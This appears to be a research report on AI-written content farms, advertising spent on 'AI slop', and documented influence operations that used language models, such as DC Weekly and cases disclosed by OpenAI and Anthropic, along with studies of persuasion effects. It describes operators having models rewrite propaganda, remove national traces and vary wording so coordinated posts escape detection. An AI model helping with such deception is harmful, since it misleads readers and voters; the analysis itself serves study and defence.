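NewsGuard's count probably misses many sites. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* describes the method behind the first count, in 2023, when analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and then checked the sites with a text classifier. Such searches miss farms that take the trouble to delete those phrases. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a system that also uses detection software from Pangram Labs, so better detection may explain part of any later growth in the count. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports a separate count of more than 15,000 sites in French alone,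 five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. So large a difference suggests that the two counts also define a site differently.

*Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) measured articles instead of sites. It covers 15.46 million English articles published by 3,074 news sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Hanley and Durumeric trained a detector on text from 19 models and set it strictly enough that it wrongly flagged only about 1% of human-written articles in a test.

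| Average share of articles flagged as machine-written | January 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% |
| Misinformation sites | 0.39% | 2.22% |

The share of machine-written articles on misinformation sites rose nearly sixfold but was still small. Most of the growth was on obscure sites. Among sites outside the 10 million most popular, the share rose by 3.4 percentage points on misinformation sites and 2.1 points on mainstream ones. Among the 10,000 most popular, it rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 coincided with a clear increase on misinformation sites and small mainstream ones, but not on large mainstream ones.

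The starting levels in the table are no higher than the detector's error rate, so they could be largely mistakes. The increases are more believable, since the error rate should have stayed about the same. The strict setting also makes the detector miss more machine-written text. It missed more than a third of the human-written news articles that ChatGPT had rewritten, which are the kind of text a plagiarist would publish. Not every flagged article comes from a content farm. News agencies had used software for routine market reports since at least 2019, and finance was the main subject of the flagged articles on mainstream sites.

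More recent figures for press releases are much higher. Pangram Labs found AI-generated text in 48% of June 2026 releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, roughly double the share a year earlier (Aerts, *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, 2026). That includes releases that people wrote with some AI help. Companies have always used press releases to promote themselves, so we can't assume the same share for news articles or the web as a whole. But the figure does show how far machine writing can spread outside content farms.

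### How much traffic the pages get

The best evidence on readers comes from advertisers' records, because an advert appears only when someone (or a bot) opens the page. TAG (2026), an industry body that fights advertising fraud, published an analysis of "AI slop" with the ANA in July 2026. They defined slop as low-value, mass-produced content made mainly by AI to earn money, with little or no human input. A site with machine-written match reports or well-edited AI drafts did not count.

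The analysts used two methods to estimate how much advertising spending went to slop. In the first, software examined individual pages as readers would see them and people checked the ones it flagged, which gave 1.3% of $14.8 million. The second classified whole sites and gave 2.4% of $34 million. The 11,552 sites they identified covered subjects such as recipes, hairstyles, travel and personal finance, much like Demand Media's. Nearly all the slop was on sites the analysts did not recognise, though even there only one advert in 27 appeared beside it. Established publishers had practically none.

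So thousands of sites with a vast number of pages attract one or two percent of ad spending. The advertisers in the sample had agreed to have their spending inspected and are probably more careful than most. Their exposure ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%, which suggests that a careless advertiser can still pay for a lot of slop. The estimate covers only the open web, and TAG considers social media the main and fastest-growing place for such content, including pictures and video.

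Spending on adverts doesn't show how readers arrived, either. To measure that, researchers would have to record what search engines and news feeds show for a large sample of ordinary searches and users, and weight each machine-written page by its clicks.

Brown Brothers Media found readers by buying struggling news sites whose former owners and journalists had already built an audience. It then filled the sites with AI-written articles under the names of invented writers. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company claimed 50 million page views a month. If that claim is true, the sites would earn about $250,000 a month at $5 per thousand views.

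Human farms could also draw that much traffic. Two brothers in Veles ran a health site that more than 10 million people visited every month. If each visitor opened five pages, that one site had as many views as all of Brown Brothers Media's sites combined.

### What stops a farm

Search engines can rank a content farm's pages lower in their results. In February 2011, Google introduced Panda, an update meant to favour higher-quality pages. Google then supplied 60% of the traffic to eHow, Demand Media's most popular site. Demand Media reported that visits from search fell by 20% and eHow's page views by 12%. By November, the company's freelancers were seeing 500 or fewer new assignments a day, down from tens of thousands at one time, according to Mangalindan. The company's revenue kept growing, and it said it was moving towards fewer, better articles.

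The same penalty would still leave a machine-written article profitable. Suppose a page that would have drawn 3,300 views loses a fifth of them. At $5 per thousand views, the remaining 2,640 earn $13.20. An article that cost $15 to write would then lose $1.80 instead of making $1.50, so the farm would stop commissioning such articles. An article that cost one cent would still make $13.19. To make it unprofitable, the search engine would have to remove more than 99.9% of its views, which in practice means not listing the page at all. Modest ranking penalties, which indirectly deterred human content farms, have therefore lost most of their effect.

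Cutting off the advertising works whatever a page costs to produce, because revenue per thousand views falls to zero. Boris lost interest in his sites and abandoned them when Google suspended their adverts, even though his latest post was doing well on Facebook.

Since 2023, advertisers have also excluded made-for-advertising sites, whose share of spending fell from 15% to a record low of 0.39% in the third quarter of 2025 (ANA, 2025). The two samples contain different advertisers, and those who joined the later one were already keen to avoid waste, so the fall across the whole market may have been smaller. The fall is still far larger than anything machine writing has added since.

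Made-for-advertising sites' share of ad spending rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the first meaningful increase since the start of 2025, and ANA named AI slop as a growing part of the problem. Most of the remaining sites may now be machine-made. Of the slop that TAG identified, 88% was also made-for-advertising. If slop receives 1.3% of spending, the lower estimate, the overlap is 1.1% of spending, equal to the entire made-for-advertising share. At the higher estimate, the overlap would be 2.1%, more than the entire share, so the figures can't all describe the same spending.

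Exclusion lists are also harder to maintain against machine-written sites. The usual quality checks measure whether people can see the advert and whether those people are real, and slop did slightly better than ordinary pages on both. Advertisers paid more for it, at $7.08 per thousand verified adverts compared with $6.15. The other 12% of slop did not fit the existing definitions. A farm that can build a new site for a few dollars can replace one that advertisers have blocked, which is why NewsGuard's detection system is meant to identify sites in real time.

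Publicity can also work, at least against a company with a name and known owners. Less than two weeks after the article on Brown Brothers Media, Dupré and Christian reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that the company had stopped publishing, perhaps only temporarily.

### Who pays for it

Publishers lose income when advertisers' money goes to content farms, and the harm language models add can be roughly estimated. Made-for-advertising sites took 0.4% to 0.6% of spending in 2025 and 1.1% in early 2026. If language models caused the whole rise, they added 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Even that is uncertain, because the number of advertisers supplying data rose from 35 to 66 in the same quarter, and the new ones may have been less careful. Human-run sites had taken 15% three years earlier. Freelance writers also lose income, because a farm that once paid them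 $15 for an article can now generate one for a cent's worth of computing.

For readers, the main harm is bad information. Sadeghi and colleagues find that AI content farms are often the source of false claims about health, brands and politicians. Human farms already spread such claims on a large scale. The brothers' health site in Veles told people to put a bar of soap under the sheets to relieve leg cramps, and the town's political sites claimed that Clinton was about to face criminal charges. A model that rewrites the same stories for the same readers adds little harm, though it may introduce new errors. Some sites that pose as news outlets belong to states, which want readers to believe the stories and may not care whether the adverts make money.

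Machine-written articles most clearly add to the harm on obscure subjects. In the invented example, half of the machine farm's views came from subjects that a farm with paid writers would not have covered. Someone who looked up a rare illness or an old appliance used to find a specialist's page, a forum or nothing, and may now find a fluent article that nobody has checked. The reader is better off if the article is right, but if it is wrong, nearly all of the harm is new, and few other pages exist that would correct the error.

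Searchers also lose time, even if they aren't fooled. If each of 50 million page views a month wasted ten seconds, people would lose almost 140,000 hours a month. Demand Media's critics were making the same complaint in 2010, when the company published 2 million items a year. How much worse the problem has become depends on how many of the new machine-written pages search engines show.

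## What documented influence operations gained from language models

Only the record of real operations can confirm whether language models help propagandists as much as prices and experiments suggest they could. Most of that record begins after the operation adopted a model, so it can't be compared with an earlier period. The best exception is DC Weekly, a website that published for months without a model and then switched to one.

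### DC Weekly before and after the switch

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a ready-made page design. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation, which used it to spread fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One story claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The site published more than a dozen such stories among thousands of ordinary news articles, probably to make it look genuine.

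For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded an almost complete copy of the site before its exposure and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word, mainly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. After that date the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article published by another outlet that day. One was published with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

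Other leftover notes show that the operators told the model to be cynical about NATO and to favour Republicans over Democrats. They also had the model score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which ones to rewrite.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Copying | Rewriting by a model |
| Main outlets used | The Gateway Pundit, RT | Fox News, Russian state media |
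| Articles per day (busier months before the switch = 1) | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mix of topics within an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Entropy measures the mix of topics in an article. It is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article divides its attention among more of them. Wack and colleagues describe the increase as almost a doubling, but it is about 55%. They averaged entropy across articles, so the increase shows that individual articles touched on more topics, not that the site as a whole did. The change of sources is better evidence of wider coverage, since the site had previously relied on a few highly partisan outlets. The scores for June and October 2023 are a program's confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article was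 about the subject. The rise for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten copied articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the article's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 1.2 points on a 100-point scale between the two periods. With roughly 440 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small loss of persuasiveness. Still, the copied articles came from established outlets, so coming close to them is a good result for the model.

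The model replaced copying, not paid writing, so it saved the operation no writers' wages. The operation gained text that a search for copied sentences would not trace to its source. It could also turn mainstream or Russian-language reports into English articles with the slant it wanted. Paid staff could have done this too. If the articles averaged 500 words, rewriting 94 a day would have cost about $17,000 a month at the rate estimated from Burkhard's pay at the Internet Research Agency (IRA), and more with staff who wrote good English. A state could have afforded that, but the operators had apparently not thought it worth the money.

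### Why the jump in output is hard to interpret

DC Weekly published much less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues based the figure of 2.4 on the busier months before this lull. They also used regression discontinuity, which estimates how far weekly output jumped at the date of the switch, assuming that output would otherwise have continued smoothly. This estimate probably exaggerates the model's effect, because it compares the model's first weeks with some of the quietest weeks under the old system.

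The lull may have been a temporary effect of the switch, if the operators neglected the site while they built the new system. Or the operation may have changed its managers, staff or budget, and the new team might have published more with or without a model. The site also changed its sources when it made the switch, and Hamas's attack on Israel 17 days later gave news sites more to report. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other internal changes.

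Simple software can also copy 2.4 times as many pages at almost no extra cost. The increase may therefore be due as much to a decision to publish more as to what the model made possible.

The number of articles rose 2.4 times and the effect per reading stayed about the same, but the study didn't measure how many people read each article. If most of the new articles had no readers, they did almost no direct harm. They could still have done harm indirectly by making the fabricated stories look more believable, but readers in the survey found the site no more credible after the switch.

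The operators seem to have liked the result. In the months after the exposure, several sites appeared that used the same methods and posed as news outlets from other American cities. This shows the method was cheap and easy to repeat, though operators may keep using a method because its output impresses their bosses.

### What operators used ChatGPT for

Much of the other evidence comes from AI companies that investigated their own users. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). When the company published an early set of cases in May 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo said all of the operations had mixed AI-generated material with other content. According to Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo thought AI helped operators produce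 more content and translate it, but didn't help them distribute it, which was their main problem.

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to rate how far each operation's messages spread. Category One means that a message stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its first audience. Category Four means that mainstream media picked it up, and Category Five means that prominent people amplified it. The scale does not measure how many people read or believed a message.

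The table covers four operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026.

| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Known audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Built a fake institute, largely with copied research | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mainly internal reports; some fake documents and audio scripts | Local staff did original research | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |
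| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | Editors at real outlets published the articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to comments |
| "Cyber Special Operations" (China) | Edited status reports | Hundreds of operators ran thousands of accounts | Hashtags and memes on several platforms |

The International Burke Institute called itself an expert community based in Israel and claimed members such as Noam Chomsky. It published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that investigators checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The institute attributed one article, on migration, to a professor of food science.

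The operators told ChatGPT to remove from their posts any sign that they were Russian. Yet an article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the website also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The model supplied fluent posts, but few people saw them. The institute got most of its apparent authority from stolen articles and names, which it didn't need a model to obtain.

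Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Its operators used ChatGPT largely to report to their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). They ran a research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of the centre's published material was original work by these employees. The IRA had recruited unwitting American activists in a similar way. OpenAI found signs of a link between Dark Clark and an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman who financed the IRA.

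The operators reported that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima an email forged to look as if it came from the education authorities, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about this, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Anyone who writes good Spanish could produce such an email in a few minutes, so a language model can have added very little. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of success.

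The people behind the Iranian operation used the same model for two kinds of text. They had ChatGPT write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies and were rated Category Two. They also had it improve long English articles and write pitches to editors under seven false names. The articles reached Category Four, and one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though most probably never saw the article. The difference in reach came from the outlets' existing audiences. Across all 30 operations, OpenAI found that those that got their content into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

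The model may have mattered more here than in the Russian cases. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But the nearly 100 articles appeared over about 15 months, and one person with good English could have written six or seven a month. With the model, the operators didn't have to find such a person and trust them with the secret, which may have mattered more than saving the wages.

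In the Chinese case, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A campaign went ahead anyway, and the user later had ChatGPT polish a report on it. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, the user's reports described hundreds of operators and activity on more than 300 platforms. If those reports are accurate, a large human staff was still at work in 2025. The refusal doesn't prove that the campaign ran without a language model, because operators may use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives the example of a Chinese influence operator who did.

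Other Chinese campaigns used ChatGPT for ordinary posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one that opposed the building of American data centres and another that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts that investigators found from the second campaign had little or no engagement, and OpenAI put that campaign in Category One.

Using a closed model also helped to expose several of these operations. Investigators found the Burke Institute because they were looking into machine-written posts, and the operators of Dark Clark typed detailed accounts of their work into a system that an American company monitors. If the Dark Clark operators had kept those records on their own computers, they might still be undiscovered. In such cases, using the model may have reduced the total harm by ending the operation sooner.

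### Reports from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

The most automated case is a commercial operation that Anthropic described in April 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude models to run more than 100 invented personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and also decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The people behind the operation set political goals for several clients. Their accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral. Human trolls can make the same decisions, so the model's contribution was to make them for all these personas without a troll for each one. The contact with real users suggests that such accounts can find some readers, though an interaction may be no more than one reply.

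Google's threat analysts reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that influence operators used Gemini, the company's model, for research, translation, drafting messages and inventing personas. People already did all of these jobs without language models. Iranians accounted for about three quarters of this use. Counting what operators asked Gemini for doesn't show who later read the results.

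Microsoft reported in August 2024 that nearly all the foreign groups it followed had tried AI-generated content, but many had since gone back to older methods, such as simple edits and putting a trusted organisation's logo on false information. They would have had little reason to go back if models had greatly increased their reach. However, Microsoft was describing images and video as well as text, and the groups may have returned to AI as the tools improved.

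### Practitioners in Taiwan and India

Interviews can uncover uses that no AI company or platform has detected. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 in Taiwan mostly worked against propaganda, as fact-checkers, journalists or officials. The 37 in India also included influencers, advertisers and political consultants, so only the Indian interviews include accounts from people who produced the content.

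Indian operators still paid people to post, because labour was cheap, but they used ChatGPT to vary the wording. One influencer explained that a hired writer couldn't produce as much variety. Without that variety, people who watch for coordinated posts would recognise a paid campaign, so the benefit of using the model was that more posts might go undetected.

The paraphrasing experiment by Dash and colleagues did not establish that reworded posts look more like a real consensus than copied-and-pasted posts do, though Daepp and colleagues also cite it as evidence for this. The interviews explain why operators reword their posts but don't show that readers respond differently.

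Language models also helped operators translate. Mistakes in converting the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland into Taiwan's traditional ones had long given away foreign operations, and models help operators avoid them. Ethan Tu, who founded the Taiwanese forum PTT, noticed troll accounts that argued on the forum and, at almost the same time, in English about the United States. He concluded that ordinary Taiwanese people couldn't have translated so quickly and well, though a team with bilingual staff might have. In India, a political consultant's local employees used ChatGPT to translate their messages to him into English. The English was broken but good enough for him to work in regions whose languages he didn't speak. Like the Russian and Chinese status reports, these messages were for colleagues, not the public.

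Speed may matter most just after an unexpected event. When Taiwan's government sent an alert that mistranslated a satellite launch as a missile, flurries of reworded posts followed. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared such floods to an attack that overloads a website with requests. A troll farm could also flood a forum, but it would need enough staff on duty.

Using the model didn't solve every problem with hired trolls. One interviewee had paid an operation to post comments supporting her, then found that the same accounts had previously supported the party she opposed.

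The most ambitious plans made public are those of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described about 400 pages of its internal documents. According to the documents, the company's system gathers data about individuals, profiles their opinions and uses a language model to write posts for lifelike fake accounts. The documents concern work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company had also collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network or a psychological profiling tool.

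Even if the documents are genuine and accurate, they are better evidence of what GoLaxy hoped to do than of how many people its accounts reached. A company that sells such a system also has reason to exaggerate. Since tailoring a message to one person seems to add little, GoLaxy's profiles may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than for wording the messages. Human staff could profile a few hundred politicians, but profiling a large part of a population would be new.

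### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. Most of the 78 were images, audio or video, so the review provides little evidence about text. A list of known cases is also likely to miss machine-written text, because an ordinary-looking comment attracts less attention than a fake video of a candidate.

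In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay conclude that fears about generative AI's effect on elections were overblown. In *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025), Linzer and Harper agree that AI did not cause the widespread disaster some had feared, but warn against mistaking this for stability.

Explanations for the scarcity of deepfakes that year have different implications for text. Sceptics usually point to cost and distribution, which also limit text. Daepp and colleagues think the people they interviewed were restrained more by fear of prosecution and of damage to their reputations. One Indian influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and another said that getting caught would end his career. These fears restrain people who post under a stable identity, but they hardly affect foreign operators or anonymous trolls. If this explanation is right, the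 scarcity of deepfakes is no reason to expect restraint in covert posting.

American intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to sources who described a classified 2025 assessment to Matishak (2026) for *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*. Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, with Russia's the most significant. In their report on the 2020 election, the agencies used "interference" for attacks on technical parts of the voting process, such as voter registration or ballot counting. If the newer assessment uses the word in the same way, its finding doesn't show whether the campaigns changed any minds or whether AI helped.

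The 2026 midterms are even harder to interpret. In early October, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* noted that the Trump administration had scaled back efforts against foreign disinformation while Russia, China and Iran continued their covert campaigns. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Both changes could increase the harm, so if researchers find that foreign posts reached more Americans in 2026 than in 2024, they will have to separate the effect of better models from that of weaker defences.

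Millions of people now use chatbots to look for information about elections and to write about them, as Hendrix (2026) pointed out in August in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Counting social media posts would miss any false claim a chatbot made directly to a voter, whether or not a network like Pravda had planted it.

An official assessment of the midterms of 3 November 2026 could take a long time. The public version of the report on the 2022 midterms came out in December 2023, 13 months after the vote, and the assessment of the 2024 election was still classified in September 2026, almost two years after that vote. The warnings before the 2026 midterms show only what officials expected to happen.

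### Operations that nobody has caught

These records include only operations that somebody discovered. Careless operators are easier to catch, so they are probably overrepresented. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 operations are careless and half of them get caught, while only 5% of the 40 careful ones do. The public record would then contain 30 careless operations and two careful ones, so careful operations would appear to make up about 6% of the total instead of 40%.

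Leftover prompts and notes revealed that DC Weekly and some of CopyCop's sites used language models. An operation that deletes such traces, avoids copied text and posts at a modest rate might never appear in a report. Such an operation would also be the most likely to benefit from a model, so the small audiences of the known cases can't establish that models add little.

An operation that has a large effect can't stay entirely hidden, because it has to put its claims in front of many people, and journalists, rival campaigns and fact-checkers may then ask where the claims came from. They might find a false story without finding the organisation behind it, as happened with some of Dark Clark's work, which OpenAI's report helped to attribute to Russia. Discovery also depends on how many people are looking. If governments and companies spend less on investigations, the number of known operations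 could fall while the actual number rises.

Each AI company can see only what people do with its own models. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z, and Anthropic later exposed another operation linked to the same actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that the company made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. A Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 came back the next year and made videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). Company reports also miss nearly everyone who uses an open-weight model, and open models are now often more willing to write propaganda than closed ones.

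This also makes it hard to judge how the operators divided their work. OpenAI found that Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly for reports, but the operators may have written the rest by hand or used another model. The Burke Institute's website contains clumsy machine translation, which shows that they used at least some other software.

Early removal could partly explain the small audiences, since an account deleted after a few weeks can't build a following as @TEN_GOP did. The Iranian articles appeared over about 15 months and reached outlets with large followings. But the Burke Institute registered its website in February 2025 and still had few views per post 18 months later, so early removal doesn't explain its small audience well.

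Researchers would need to compare accounts of the same age to separate the two explanations. If machine-written accounts gain real followers faster than human-run ones in the weeks before removal, their low totals are misleading. If they don't, the low totals owe more to the operators' trouble finding an audience and less to the platforms' quick action. Platforms have this information, but the reports on these operations mostly give totals or general descriptions such as "low numbers of views".

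AI companies and operators also have different reasons to slant their accounts of the results. A company wants to show that it caught a serious operation, but not that its product helped the operation succeed. Operators want to impress the people who pay them. Independent evidence, such as press coverage or official denials, is more reliable than either account, but it covers only stories that spread far enough to draw a response.

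## How much the added text changes beliefs, votes and trust

Records of influence operations show posts, shares and press coverage, but rarely whether readers changed their minds. Researchers have studied that question for human trolls and ordinary election campaigns, and their results help estimate how much a language model could add. For example, if human trolls change the vote of one reader in 10,000, making their posts 30% more effective would change only three more votes per 100,000 readers.

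### Americans who received Russian tweets

The most detailed study of a troll farm's audience covers the 2016 US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times and collected 1.2 billion posts over eight months from all the accounts those users followed. They used Twitter's lists of removed accounts to identify posts from the Internet Research Agency (IRA). They could not tell which of these posts a person had seen, so they counted every one in the person's timeline as an exposure.

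The timelines contained almost 680,000 Russian posts, but 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of them, or roughly 140 posts a day each. The top 10% received 98%, and the other 90% saw an average of about ten posts each over the eight months. Posts from news outlets were much more evenly spread, with 1% of respondents receiving 24% of them. In the last month of the campaign, when the IRA was most active, the average timeline had 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

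People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. If the IRA had used a language model to post ten times as much, most of the extra posts would probably have gone to the same few people, who already had more than they could read and were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

Eady and colleagues also asked respondents about eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, in April and again in late October. Those with more Russian posts in their timelines did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

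The estimated effect of the Russian posts on votes was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so the top of the interval comes to 0.16 points across the whole electorate. That would change the margin by at most 0.33 points, if all those voters had switched from Clinton. A change of that size could have reversed the result in Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but not in Wisconsin, which he won by 0.77, and Clinton could not have won the election with Michigan alone.

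These are correlations, so other differences between people with many Russian posts in their feeds and people with few could have hidden an effect. The study also leaves out Facebook and the hacking of political opponents.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion from much less evidence. The researchers surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October and again in November 2017. Between the surveys, 44 of them had their first contact with an IRA account, for example by liking one of its tweets or following someone who mentioned it. These 44 showed no significant change compared with 1,106 people who had no contact, on six measures that included their feelings about the other party and the number of political accounts they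 followed. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be large for a few tweets.

A second analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had contact with trolls. It also found no significant effect, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. Among respondents who interacted with trolls, those interactions made up 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

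Some evidence points the other way. In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) found that the trolls posted 35% less in English on Russian public holidays. Most Americans don't notice these holidays, so a change in American politics on those days might be due to the drop in tweets. In betting markets on the 2016 election, the Democrats' odds were highest on Russian holidays, which the researchers consider consistent with successful interference.

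The result depends on very few days. The researchers counted seven holidays a year, and their 2016 market data began in November 2014, so it covered about 14 holidays before the election. Only one fell in the last four months of the campaign. Odds also reflect what traders expect, and traders may react to a quieter day on Twitter even if no voter does. For the average respondent in Eady and colleagues' study, a 35% cut during the final month would have removed one to two posts a day from a timeline that also had about 140 posts a day from politicians and national news media.

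### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Real election campaigns also change very few votes, even though they have lists of voters, local staff and no need to hide, so the IRA may not have done badly only because its staff were foreigners in disguise. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing studies in which real campaigns used letters, phone calls, adverts and visits to contact some American voters and not others, mostly at random.

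| Type of contest and timing | Average effect on vote choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

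An effect of 0.13 points is about one voter in 800, which Kalla and Broockman regard as zero in practice. They then ran nine studies of their own with an organisation that canvasses door to door, and the average effect was again zero. They argue that most voters choose by party label in a general election, and that by the last weeks voters have already heard the arguments from the news media. Early contact can have an effect, but it seems to fade before election day. Primaries and ballot measures have no party labels, so voters are easier to persuade, although the average effect in primaries is too uncertain to rule out zero.

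Such experiments are often criticised for exposing people to too little persuasion. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire advertising campaign. In the eight months before the 2020 presidential election, the left-leaning non-profit Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Trump and for Biden in five closely contested states. It chose voters who seemed persuadable and paid little attention to politics, and withheld the adverts from a random group of them. The others received an average of 754 adverts each.

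Turnout among the 1,999,282 voters was 0.06 percentage points lower in the group that received the adverts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The adverts seem to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these two effects was only just statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure whom people voted for, so the adverts may also have changed some votes without the study detecting it.

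Acronym's campaign cost $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. It raised turnout among Biden leaners by 0.4 percentage points, so each extra vote from this group cost about $1,100. If a model had written adverts that were a quarter more effective, the increase would have been 0.5 points, or one more voter in every thousand. Russia reportedly spent $150,000 on Facebook adverts in 2016. At Acronym's cost per voter, that would have bought the same amount of advertising for about 34,000 people and brought out roughly 130 extra voters. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the Russian adverts changed turnout enough to affect the election.

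### Whether demand limits false news

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) use this kind of evidence to argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They first consider the demand for misinformation.

Misinformation is already plentiful and free, and much of it goes unnoticed. Adding more false stories will attract more readers only if people want more of them than they can already get. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that their popularity depends on what people are inclined to believe. The details of a story also matter less than the view it supports, so someone who distrusts vaccines doesn't need a new story when thousands already exist.

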